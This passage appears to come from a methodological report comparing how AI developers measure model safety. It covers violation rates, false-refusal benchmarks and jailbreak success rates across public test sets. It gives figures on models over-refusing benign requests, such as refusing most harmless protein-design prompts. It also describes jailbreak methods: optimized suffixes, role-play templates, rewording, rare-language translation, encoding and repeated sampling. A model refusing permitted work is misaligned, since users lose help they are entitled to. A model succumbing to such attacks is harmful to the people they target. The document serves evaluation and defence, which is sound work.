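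Prompts chosen this way can also make other companies' models look safer than they are. A set based on the failures of OpenAI's models will include those models' weaknesses but may miss weaknesses specific to Qwen or Llama. A fairer set would include failures from every model in the comparison, or use prompts chosen before any of the models were run.

### "Harmful" prompts with acceptable answers

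All these comparisons assume that the prompts ask for something the policy forbids. That assumption can fail even for a public set that anyone can check, as it did for the 160 "harmful" prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues examined. The prompts came from an earlier study and were each meant to violate the usage policies of major providers, including Google, OpenAI and Meta. For prompts sent without any jailbreak, that study reported success rates from 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% for Vicuna 7B, with rates of 80 to 94% in some categories, such as adult content.

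The prompts behind those rates were not dangerous enough to make the rates alarming. One was a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, and another was about how adult performers manage their online presence.

Many of the political prompts had a different fault. They began with "Can you", which made them questions about the model's ability rather than requests. In response to one such prompt about campaign materials for different demographic groups, Llama 3 offered to help and requested more details, apparently interpreting the campaign as a marketing campaign. A judge that marked this response as a violation would be counting an offer to help as political propaganda.

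Whether a prompt counts as harmful can also change over time. OpenAI has changed its usage policy several times since the original study, so the reviewers had to find the version that was probably in force then. Developers who keep a test set for years have the same problem, because an answer that broke the policy when they wrote the prompt may be acceptable now.

Outsiders can't inspect an internal set for such faults, so they depend on the developer to find them. OpenAI found one after GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hate, compared with 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It traced the lower score to requests to translate text with forbidden content, and its policies allow such translations. OpenAI kept the score in the table and added a note, which was good practice. But developers have more reason to look for faulty prompts after a bad score than after a good one, so they may mostly find the errors that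 make their models look worse.

### Tracking versions of a model

An internal violation rate is most useful for measuring change between versions of one developer's models. The comparison is valid only if the developer keeps the test set, policy and judge the same, or reruns the old model when any of them changes instead of copying its score from an earlier report.

Comparing violation rates from internal test sets can be misleading, as OpenAI's scores for gpt-5.1-thinking show. In November 2025, OpenAI reported that the model scored 0.860 on non-violent illicit requests and 0.930 on violence. In April 2026, it reported scores of 0.990 and 0.800 for the same model on a test set with the same name. The model's violation rate had apparently fallen from 14% to 1% for non-violent illicit requests and risen from 7% to 20% for violence.

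Some of the difference may come from the model, because OpenAI uses the latest version of each older model for these comparisons. But OpenAI says this should change the scores only slightly, so the test probably changed too. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warns that its policies, judges and datasets change over time and that readers generally shouldn't compare scores from different cards directly.

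Comparing scores from different tests can produce a large error. In the April table, where OpenAI ran both models on the same test, GPT-5.5 scored 0.3 percentage points higher than gpt-5.1-thinking on non-violent illicit requests. Comparing GPT-5.5's score of 0.993 with the 0.860 that OpenAI first published for gpt-5.1-thinking gives a difference of 13 percentage points.

Developers can also rename or merge categories. In May 2026, OpenAI renamed "violence" to "gore" and merged "harassment" into "hate". The renaming didn't affect the test, but the merger did, so a hate score from May isn't comparable with one from April.

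When both versions answer the same prompts, the developer can use a paired test, which is better at detecting real changes than comparing two overall rates. OpenAI used one called McNemar's test to compare GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant. The test uses only the prompts that one model passed and the other failed, and calculates how likely chance alone would be to produce a split at least this uneven between the two models.

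Whether a change in the overall rate is statistically significant doesn't depend only on its size. GPT-5.5 Instant's violation rate for sexual content was 5.1 points higher than its predecessor's, a statistically significant increase. Its rate for hate was 7.7 points higher, but that increase wasn't significant, perhaps because the category had fewer prompts or because the two models disagreed on more of them in both directions. Readers can't run the significance test from published rates, because it requires the verdict on each prompt.

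Developers of open-weight models have an advantage here because the weights they released don't change, so they can rerun an old model exactly as people downloaded it.

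## Reading false-refusal rates alongside violation rates

A new version of a model can have a lower violation rate than the old one without being any better at recognising harmful requests, because refusing more requests of every kind also lowers the rate. Only a test on acceptable requests can show whether this has happened.

In this invented example, three models each respond to 200 harmful prompts and 200 acceptable ones, always with either a refusal or a full answer.

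| Model | Violation rate | False-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% |
| B | 4% | 40% |
| C | 10% | 5% |

A has the lowest violation rate and C has the highest, but A is useless, and B refuses two in five acceptable requests. The choice between B and C depends on how many harmful requests the model will get and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose the model gets 10,000 requests like the test prompts, 100 of them harmful. B would give 4 harmful answers and refuse 3,960 acceptable requests, while C would give 10 harmful answers and refuse 495 acceptable requests. Preventing six harmful answers might be worth 3,465 extra refusals if the answers were about biological weapons, but probably not if they were rude jokes.

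Meta's paired results for Llama 3 often leave readers to choose between a lower violation rate and a lower false-refusal rate. Both rates also need to come from the same setup. If a developer measures violations with a strict system prompt and false refusals without one, the two rates describe different configurations of the model.

### How developers test for false refusals

Models rarely refuse everyday prompts, so a random sample of them would reveal little. Testers instead use acceptable prompts that resemble harmful ones.

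*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts written by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings, as in "execute a plan", and others ask about violence in a video game or a fictional character's private details. The researchers then wrote 200 unsafe contrasts by changing as few words as possible. For example, a question about killing a Python process (a running computer program) became a question about killing a person. A model that reacts only to alarming words will treat both versions alike.

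XSTest's 450 prompts are all single questions in English. Each type has 25 safe prompts, so one response changes the false-refusal rate for that type by 4 percentage points. The set has also become too easy for some models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3 70B answered nearly all the safe questions properly.

Cui and colleagues automated the prompt writing to get a larger and harder set. Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories and rewrote each one as five prompts that were supposed to be harmless. Three other models labeled the rewritten prompts, and the researchers kept those that a majority labeled safe. The resulting benchmark, OR-Bench, has 80,000 of these prompts, including about 1,000 hard ones that at least three of the largest or newest models refused. It also has 600 harmful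 prompts to identify models that answer everything.

The hard subset has the same selection bias as a violation test built from one model's failures. It could also contain a higher share of mislabelled prompts. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote may still be harmful, or about 1,400 of the 80,000. Models are more likely to refuse those prompts, and the hard subset was chosen from prompts that models refused. A model that correctly refuses a mislabelled prompt would lose points.

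*FalseReject* has 16,000 prompts in 44 categories, generated through an adversarial exchange between several AI agents. It tested 29 models, found that over-refusal was still common, and provided training examples that reduce it. A developer that trains on these examples should say so, because its model may do better on *FalseReject* than on other questions that merely look risky.

Outsiders can't inspect internal borderline sets, such as Meta's, but even public sets can rank models differently. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) generated a new set of acceptable prompts and used rank correlation to compare its ranking of models with the rankings from older sets. Rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation was 0.78 with OR-Bench and −0.25 with XSTest, but with so few models, −0.25 is too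 weak to show any relation. A low false-refusal rate on XSTest may therefore be a poor predictor of how a model handles harder prompts.

### What counts as a refusal

Many responses fall between a flat refusal and a full answer. Röttger and colleagues sorted every response by hand into full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. Full refusals include replies that only redirect the user, such as a suggestion to decorate a piñata instead of smashing it. A partial refusal answers in part and refuses in part. The models they tested are now old, but the results illustrate how much the definition of refusal matters.

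| Model and setup | Full refusals only | Full and partial refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38.0% | 59.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14.0% | 29.6% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 18.8% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 8.4% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Whether partial refusals count matters most for figures of speech. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 12% of these prompts and fully or partially refused 80%. It often objected to the literal meaning of a phrase, such as "killing" time at an airport, and then answered the user's question.

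A false-refusal rate may also leave out unnecessary warnings. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) scores responses to harmless instructions from 1 to 5. A score of 2 means that the model complied but added unnecessary warnings, and 3 means that it did only part of the task or asked for confirmation it didn't need. Only scores of 4 and 5, for explicit refusals, count towards the false-refusal rate, so a model that added unnecessary warnings to every reply could still have a rate of zero.

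There are good reasons for either choice. A warning may annoy users, but they still get the answer, whereas a robot that stops halfway through a task may be no more useful than one that never starts. Developers can publish the share of responses in each class, as Röttger and colleagues did, so that readers can apply their own definition.

### RefusalBench and Youden's J

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on requests for help with protein design. Its 141 prompts are in 47 groups of three, and the prompts in each group ask for the same kind of work on different targets. The benign prompt concerns a human protein, the borderline prompt a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use prompt a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. "Dual-use" means the work could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. Each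 model answered every prompt five times with the same system prompt, and three language models classified the responses by majority vote.

The overall refusal rate was 30.2% when the researchers counted direct refusals and redirections. It was 31.5% with empty, cut-off or off-topic responses added, and 47.3% with partial answers as well. They report that the broader definition hardly changed the overall ranking of models. On dual-use prompts, however, it reversed the order of two models. MiniMax M2.7 refused 14% of the time and DeepSeek R1 never did, but counting partial answers as refusals raises their rates to 33% and 36%.

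Weidener and colleagues also ranked the models by Youden's J, which combines the two kinds of error in one number:

J = share of harmful prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

A model that refuses every harmful prompt and no benign ones has a J of 1. A model that refuses both kinds equally often has a J of 0, whether it refuses everything, nothing or a random half. A negative J means the model refuses benign prompts more often than harmful ones.

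In the invented example, where every response to a harmful prompt is either a refusal or a violation, the three models have these scores:

- A: 1.00 − 1.00 = 0
- B: 0.96 − 0.40 = 0.56
- C: 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85

This exactly reverses the ranking by violation rate. RefusalBench has similar reversals. The first J in the table below counts the dual-use prompts as harmful. The second uses a separate set of 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse.

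| Model | All prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J, dual-use | J, clearly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 2.7% | 0.4% | 6.8% | 0.064 | 0.889 |
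| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.013 | 0.013 |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate of all 19 models, but its J was close to zero because it refused nearly all the benign prompts too. DeepSeek V3.2 had a similar J because it answered almost everything. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate but first by the dual-use J.

Both Claude models refused every dual-use prompt, so a test with only harmful prompts would show no change between versions. But the newer model usually refused 23 prompts that the older one had usually answered, and 21 of them were benign.

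J depends heavily on which prompts the evaluator treats as harmful. The dual-use prompts describe legitimate research. For example, a scientist might want a protein that binds to a toxin to detect or neutralise it. Nemotron 3 Super usually helped with these requests but refused 89% of the clearly harmful ones. Its J is therefore very low when the dual-use prompts count as harmful and high when only the clearly harmful ones do. Which measure is fairer depends on whether a model should help with dual-use research. Kimi K2.6 has a low J on both measures, so the finding about it doesn't depend on that judgment.

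J also weights the two errors equally and does not show which one a model makes. A model that refused 56% of harmful prompts and no benign ones would have the same J as model B, although it would be far more dangerous. Developers should therefore publish J only alongside the two rates used to calculate it.

These results may not apply to open-weight models that people run themselves. Weidener and colleagues reached every model through a hosted service, and some services filter content before or after the model processes it. The researchers suspect that such filtering explains many of the Claude refusals. They didn't test whether Kimi K2.6 refuses as often when run from downloaded weights without a filter.

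### Whether safer models refuse more acceptable requests

Two studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about whether safer models refuse acceptable requests more often. If they always did, a low violation rate would be a warning sign of frequent false refusals.

Deniz and colleagues tested 24 models on 1,768 harmful prompts and 684 acceptable ones. They report a rank correlation of 0.836 between safety and false refusals, so the safer models generally refused more acceptable requests. The Qwen 3.5 models, for example, responded safely to 98–99% of harmful prompts but helped with only 78–84% of acceptable ones. Cui and colleagues earlier found a correlation of 0.89 across 32 models.

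The 0.836 correlation appears to leave out Google's four Gemma 3 models. With them included, the correlation in the published scores is about 0.77. Gemma 3 4B is an exception to the pattern because it responded safely to 91.4% of harmful prompts and helpfully to 99.6% of acceptable ones. But the family's safety scores are uncertain because Deniz and colleagues report 85.5% for Gemma 3 27B in one table and 13.5% in another.

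Nakao and Takemoto found almost no relation between violation rates and false-refusal rates. They had 72 models plan the actions of a simulated hospital robot and gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm, plus a harmless version of each. The rank correlation between the two rates was −0.099. That is too close to zero to be evidence of a trade-off, which would produce a negative correlation because models with lower violation rates would have higher false-refusal rates.

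The acceptable prompts may explain part of the difference. Deniz and colleagues generated questions close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, then favoured the ones that best separated the models. Nakao and Takemoto had GPT-5.4 rewrite each harmful instruction so that it served the patient's welfare, which probably made the harmless versions easier to recognise. 44 of the 72 models refused fewer than 10% of these harmless versions, which leaves little variation in which to detect a correlation. Cautious models may also have asked for confirmation instead of refusing, and the false-refusal rate excludes those responses.

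The results also depend on which models are tested. Nakao and Takemoto included models with as few as 0.6 billion parameters, and a weak model can make both kinds of error. Llama 3.2 3B refused 57% of the harmless instructions, and its violation rate, like that of every Llama model in the study, was above 60%. In another experiment, the researchers gave MedGemma 4B, a medical model, prompts with an added reminder to act responsibly. Its false-refusal rate rose from 7.0% to 96.3%, while its violation rate stayed above 70%.

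Mixing weak and strong models can hide a trade-off among similar ones. The correlation between violations and false refusals was −0.893 among seven Claude models and −0.821 among seven Gemini models. These results are tentative because the samples are small and the researchers looked within families after noticing the pattern. They suggest that a developer adjusting one family may face a trade-off that an industry-wide comparison would miss. Neither study found a relationship reliable enough to estimate one rate from the other.

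### Benign control prompts for encoded requests

Some safety tests disguise harmful requests by encoding the text, to find out whether a model still refuses them. A high refusal rate may only mean that the model refuses everything in that format. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* by encoding acceptable requests as well.

They gave four open-weight models 100 harmful requests and 100 acceptable ones on the same themes, first in plain text and then with many characters replaced. Their "harm gap" uses the same formula as J.

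| Model | Plain: harmful refused | Plain: acceptable refused | Plain: gap | Encoded: harmful refused | Encoded: acceptable refused | Encoded: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 0.82 | 99% | 99% | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 0.81 | 91% | 30% | 0.61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 0.79 | 93% | 48% | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 0.37 | 91% | 63% | 0.28 |

The four models look about equally safe when judged only on encoded harmful requests, and Llama looks the safest. But Llama refused as many acceptable requests as harmful ones, while Qwen still distinguished between the two fairly well.

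Encoded requests usually come with instructions that tell the model how to handle the text. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with the same instructions around plain text to separate the effect of the instructions from that of the encoding. Llama refused 83% of the acceptable requests, so the instructions caused most of its false refusals. The encoding caused most of Qwen's additional refusals, since Qwen refused only 12% of the plain-text requests.

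A test without acceptable prompts can also miss an improvement. Zhang and colleagues tested Tülu 3 at three stages of its safety and instruction training. Between the first and last stages, the model's refusal rate for encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, a drop that could be due to chance. Its refusal rate for encoded acceptable requests fell from 79% to 48%, so the harm gap rose from 0.20 to 0.46. A developer that reported only refusals of harmful requests would have recorded a small decline in safety.

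The size of the effect depends on the encoding. With a second encoding, Llama's gap was 0.18 instead of zero. Mistral refused every request in that encoding because it couldn't decode the text, so testers also need to check that the model can decode their requests. All four models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

A developer might reasonably want its model to refuse all encoded text, since few legitimate users send any. Readers would still need the refusal rate on acceptable encoded requests to know whether the model is detecting harm or rejecting the format.

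## Comparing attack success rates on public jailbreak sets

Two developers who both report a HarmBench score may have run different tests, even though readers can inspect its prompts, unlike those in an internal test set. An attack success rate depends on the harmful goals, the attacks, the number of tries per goal and the judge. A public benchmark usually specifies only some of these, and developers sometimes change even those while keeping the benchmark's name.

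### What HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT specify

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier jailbreak papers used at least nine different evaluation setups, and proposes a single benchmark to replace them. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) adds a public leaderboard and an archive of the jailbreak prompts behind each result. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) focuses more on judges, which often counted a useless answer as a success because it didn't contain a refusal.

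| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 510, of which 400 are text only | 100, plus 100 harmless requests on the same topics | 313 in six categories |
| Model settings | No randomness; 512 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer | No randomness; 150 tokens by default; set system prompts | Open |
| Attacks | Supplies 18 methods; users choose | Open; users submit their own | Open; the paper tries 37 |
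| Judge | A fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, plus text matching for copyright | Llama 3 70B with a set prompt | A language model with a rubric, or a small fine-tuned model |
| Success | A clear attempt at the task, even a faulty one | A yes-or-no verdict | A score from 0 to 1 for useful detail |

All three specify the goals and the judge, but none requires a particular attack. One of HarmBench's 18 methods is to send the harmful request unchanged, which is how Microsoft and Stanford can publish HarmBench results without any jailbreaks. Users also choose which goals to include. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) bases its main HarmBench results on 159 plain requests, leaving out the goals about copyright and those that come with a background document or an image.

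The benchmarks also disagree about what success is. If a model tries to write malicious software and the code doesn't work, HarmBench counts a success, because it tries to measure a model's safeguards separately from its skill. StrongREJECT measures how much an attacker would gain from the answer:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is, and the benchmark rescales both ratings to between 0 and 1. An answer with ratings of 2 and 4 scores (0.25 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.5. The average over all prompts isn't a success rate, since an average of 0.5 could mean that half the answers were fully useful or that all were half useful.

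HarmBench's attack success rate is the share of altered prompts that work, so its denominator differs from that of most other rates. An attack may produce several altered prompts for each goal. If one of ten works, that goal contributes 0.1 to the total, but it would contribute 1 in a test that counts goals with at least one success.

These choices can change a result tenfold. HarmBench and JailbreakBench both tested Llama 2 7B Chat with an attack that uses the model's weights to search for a string of characters to add to the request. The attack success rate was 31.8% on HarmBench and 3% on JailbreakBench. JailbreakBench attributes its generally lower rates for this attack to harder goals and a stricter judge. The length limit may also have contributed, since HarmBench found that it could change success rates by up to 30% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases.

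### The different tests called StrongREJECT

The gpt-oss model card reports results on "StrongReject" and cites Souly and colleagues. But OpenAI describes a different test, in which it inserts known jailbreaks into prompts from its own refusal tests and scores the responses with its own policy graders.

| | Published StrongREJECT | "StrongReject" in the gpt-oss card |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 313, public | OpenAI's own, unpublished |
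| Jailbreaks | Any the user chooses | Known ones; names and number blank |
| Judge | Rubric or fine-tuned model, both public | OpenAI's policy graders |
| What the judge looks for | Specific, convincing help with the goal | Any breach of OpenAI's policy |
| Result | Average score; lower is safer | "not_unsafe" rate; higher is safer |

The two tests could grade the same response in opposite ways. If a model replies to a jailbreak with slurs but never answers the question, the response may break OpenAI's policy on hate, yet it would score close to zero on the StrongREJECT rubric because it doesn't help with the attacker's goal. The scales also run in opposite directions. OpenAI's score of 0.979 for gpt-oss-120b on non-violent crime is a good result, but on StrongREJECT's published scale it would mean the model gave attackers almost everything they asked for.

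OpenAI's scores are probably so high because of the base prompts it chose. The card doesn't specify which of its two refusal sets the prompts came from, but the scores suggest it was the older, easier one. On the newer Production set, gpt-oss-120b broke the policy in 31% of non-violent illicit conversations without any jailbreak. Adding jailbreaks to those conversations is unlikely to have cut the rate to 2%. The difference between the two figures mostly reflects the easier requests in the jailbreak test, so it doesn't mean that jailbreaks hardly affect gpt-oss.

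The row is still useful for its original purpose, comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, but it can't support a comparison with another company's model. The three models' scores are within about two points of each other in every category, which supports OpenAI's statement that they perform similarly against known jailbreaks.

*Olmo 3* also reports "StrongReject" scores, which range from 75.9 to 90.7. Ai2 used WildGuard as the judge instead of the published rubric or OpenAI's graders. Higher scores appear to mean safer responses, as they do in OpenAI's results. gpt-oss-120b scores higher than every model Ai2 tested, but differences in the prompts, the jailbreaks or the judge could account for the entire lead.

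Researchers have adapted StrongREJECT in other ways:

- *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses all 313 prompts but has Llama Guard and WildGuard judge the responses.
- *Deep Ignorance* (2025) changes the rubric to ask how correct an answer is instead of how convincing.
- *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses the official rubric but counts a prompt as a failure if any one of several responses qualifies.

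Each change may suit its study, and the second is arguably an improvement, since a convincing answer can be wrong. Some substitutions also make little difference. *TamperBench* (2026) scored the same models with both official StrongREJECT judges and found largely the same patterns. This isn't surprising, because Souly and colleagues trained one judge on the other's scores.

### How many tries the attacker gets

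Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a model that refuses a request once may answer it the next time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

probability of at least one success in K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 39% for 50 attempts and 98% for 392. The attack success rate therefore depends on the number of attempts allowed, even though the model's safety doesn't change.

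The last number comes from a real comparison. An earlier study introduced a jailbreak that leaves the request unaltered and samples many responses under different generation settings. It reported a success rate of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B, against 0.31 for an attack that adds an optimized string to the request. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the 0.89 was based on the best of 392 responses per goal (eight under each of 49 settings), while the 0.31 was based on a single response. They suggest it would have been fairer to test 392 of the 500 strings that the second attack produced during its search.

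Chouldechova and colleagues then checked how much repeated sampling could achieve with fixed settings. They sent the 160 "harmful" prompts that they had found so flawed, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at an unusually high temperature, and counted a prompt as a success if any of its responses qualified. The success rate was 0.83. The study that first used those prompts had reported 0.31 for a single response and 0.88 for the best of its 17 jailbreaks, which had about 50 tries per goal. Most of the other jailbreaks scored below 0.6 on this model. The 0.83 and 0.88 aren't strictly comparable because Chouldechova and colleagues used a slightly different judge, but most of the best jailbreak's apparent effectiveness could have come from the number of tries.

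Because of the flawed prompts, 0.83 overstates how often Llama 2 did something harmful. The more recent *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 2 7B on 50 clearly harmful requests at a common default temperature. With one response per request, the success rate was zero, so a refusal rate based on single responses would have shown no failures. With 100 responses per request, the success rate was 50% according to the strictest of three automated judges, and about 42% according to the researchers' own informal reading.

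The formula can't convert a published one-attempt rate into a many-attempt rate, because p differs between goals. Suppose one model has a 2% chance of complying with any given harmful request on each attempt, while another always complies with 5% of requests and never with the rest. With one attempt per goal, the success rate is 2% for the first model and 5% for the second. With 100 attempts per goal, it rises to 87% for the first but stays at 5% for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues observed a similar effect on Llama 2. Raising the temperature barely changed the one-attempt rate except at the highest settings, but it gave more prompts a small chance of success, so the rate for the best of 49 responses rose.

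Evaluations can also run the same attack with different budgets. JailbreakBench allows up to 90 tries per goal for an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, while Nguyen and colleagues allowed up to nine. They also showed that such choices can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On the model Vicuna 7B, an attack that rewords the request succeeded for 64% of goals with up to 25 responses per goal, and one that wraps the request in a fictional scenario succeeded for 32% with one response per goal. When both had up to five responses, the rates were 16% and 66%. The first attack's rate may have fallen partly because the researchers also cut its separate searches from five to one.

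Attacks that use the same number of responses can take different amounts of effort, because some require most of it beforehand. The strongest attack in JailbreakBench averaged only 25 queries per goal on Llama 2, but that excludes the queries used to prepare its template and starting text. A curve of success rates at several budgets, such as 1, 10 and 100 responses, would be the most informative result. A developer that publishes only one figure should at least state the budget and give the rate for unaltered requests at the same budget, so readers can see how much the jailbreak adds.

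### Which attack, and how well tuned

The choice of attack can create a large gap between two models or remove it. Chao and colleagues ran four attacks on the same 100 goals, with these success rates:

| Type of attack | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular role-play template | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request rewritten by another model | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
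| Optimized string | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| Hand-tuned template with an optimized string | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

Llama 2 looks far safer than Vicuna if only the role-play template is used, but there is no meaningful difference between them under the hand-tuned attack. Even the first three attacks together would have made Llama 2 look almost impossible to jailbreak, so low success rates on several attacks don't prove that a model is safe if all of those attacks are weak against it.

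Mazeika and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger test. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model did badly against at least one attack. Developers therefore have to decide how to combine the results, and an average can hide a serious weakness. Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. The best single jailbreak had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.74 on each model. When they used the most effective jailbreak for each prompt, the scores rose to between 0.95 and 0.99. An attacker who can try several methods will come closer to these higher scores.

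Tuning can also bias the comparison. A researcher presenting a new attack has good reason to tune it carefully and run older ones with their default settings. A developer testing its own model has reason to tune attacks less, because a badly tuned attack makes the model look safer. JailbreakBench places no limits on how people configure the attacks they submit, though it asks them to record the configuration. This makes sense for a leaderboard meant to find the strongest attack, but two results for the same type of attack may reflect very different amounts of tuning.

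### Attacks optimized on another model

Some attacks need access to a model's weights, so researchers can't run them directly on closed models. Instead, they optimize the attack on an open model and reuse the resulting prompts, which is called a transfer attack. For example, the optimized strings in JailbreakBench succeeded for 80% of goals on Vicuna, the open model Chao and colleagues used to find them, 47% on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4.

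The rates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 depend on how closely those models resemble Vicuna in the relevant way, as well as on how safe they are. If someone had optimized the strings on GPT-4, the order might have been different. A public file of ready-made jailbreak prompts also tests models unequally, because its prompts are tailored to the model family used to develop them and are hardest on that family.

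This matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones because, as with phi-4, an attacker can optimize against the downloaded model. A low success rate for a transfer attack is therefore only a minimum for what a determined attacker could achieve. Add-on defences have the same limitation, according to Chao and colleagues. When they reused their attack strings for Vicuna on a version with a filter for unnatural text, the success rate fell from 80% to 3%, but they warn that an attack designed around the filter might do better.

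### Models that don't understand the altered prompt

A jailbreak works only if the model can understand it. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Of the 50 Vicuna responses they read, 31 just translated the request back into English. Under their strictest judge, the attack success rate on Vicuna was 24% for plain English requests and 6% for translated ones, even though the attack could use the best response from four languages. Translation made Vicuna look safer by confusing it. A judge that only checked for refusal phrases erred the other way and counted every translated request as a success.

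A jailbreak that gets past a refusal can also make the answer worse. Souly and colleagues tested this with Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. Dolphin would answer the harmful requests without a jailbreak, so any drop in its scores when one was used would reflect a loss of ability. The jailbreaks that were best at stopping other models from refusing also tended to lower Dolphin's scores. The researchers found a similar result when they applied the same jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and gave them to GPT-4o.

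A weak model may therefore do well on jailbreak tests because it can't follow the altered prompt, and a more capable successor that can follow it may do worse. The size of this effect depends on the type of judge. StrongREJECT gives a model a better safety score for an incompetent attempt, but HarmBench doesn't. Both benchmarks count a response as safe if the model misunderstands the prompt, and *AnchorRep* (2026) explicitly labels garbled responses as safe. Counting such responses as safe is reasonable for measuring present harm, since an attacker can't use gibberish, but they aren't evidence of good safety training.

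Larger models may have the same problem. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one, and lists failure to interpret the altered prompts as one possible reason.

Harmless control prompts, like the ones that Zhang and colleagues encoded, can also reveal this problem. JailbreakBench includes 100 harmless requests that are convenient controls. Even when these requests were unaltered, Llama 2 refused more than 60% of them, while Vicuna refused 9%. Some of Llama 2's resistance to the first three attacks may come from a tendency to refuse anything on a sensitive topic.

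### Training on published prompts

Once a jailbreak is public, developers can train their models to refuse it. This benefits users, because attackers will try public jailbreaks first. But it also means a good score on those jailbreaks may not predict how the model will handle new ones.

Some of the evidence is circumstantial. The popular role-play template in JailbreakBench worked for 90% of goals on Vicuna but for none on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched its models against it. Souly and colleagues found that optimized strings worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B, and they suggest that the newer models may have been trained to resist them. Neither group could inspect the training data, and better general safety training could also explain both results.

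An experiment by Mazeika and colleagues provides more direct evidence. They trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, to resist optimized strings, generating new strings throughout the training. That attack's success rate fell to 5.9% against Zephyr, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B and 30.2% against Llama 2 13B. But both Llama 2 models were safer than Zephyr on average across a wider range of attacks. The training helped against every attack, although it helped less against those that worked differently, such as having another model rewrite the request. A developer that reported only the first result could truthfully say its model was about five times as resistant as Llama 2.

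The goals can leak into training data, just as the attacks can. HarmBench asks people not to tune models on its 410 test goals or on goals with the same meaning, but outsiders can't check this when a model's training data is secret. The benchmarks also overlap, so a developer could avoid JailbreakBench and still train on many of its goals. Of JailbreakBench's 100 goals, 27 come from HarmBench and a related competition, and 18 come from AdvBench, an older set that also supplied about a tenth of StrongREJECT's prompts.

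Ai2 publishes the tool it uses to find leaked test questions in its training data. The tool looks for short runs of words that appear in both a test question and a training document, and gives more weight to unusual ones. This works well for copies and lightly edited versions, but it could miss a harmful request that someone had reworded completely. The tool also can't show whether a model has learned to recognise harm or the style of a jailbreak. Maple and colleagues warn that developers may train models to recognise the style instead of the harm, and they keep their attack prompts secret partly to make this harder.

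A tester who suspects a leak can write new requests with the same goals and compare the results. If a model refuses the published requests far more often than the new ones, it has probably learned the published wording. Testers can still use a public set that fails this check to see whether a model resists old attacks, since some models don't.

### Whether public sets at least allow replication

Whatever their faults, public jailbreak sets have an advantage over internal ones because other people can rerun the tests. JailbreakBench stores the exact prompts, the model's responses, the judge's verdicts and the attack's configuration, so a reader who doubts a particular success can inspect it.

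But a replication needs more than a public set of goals. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed papers on jailbreaks and found that definitions of the attack success rate were often ambiguous and that the accompanying code often left out the calculation. They ran new experiments for their case study because the saved data from earlier ones wasn't detailed enough to reanalyze. OpenAI's "StrongReject" row is even harder to replicate because its prompts and graders are private, although it has the name of a public benchmark.

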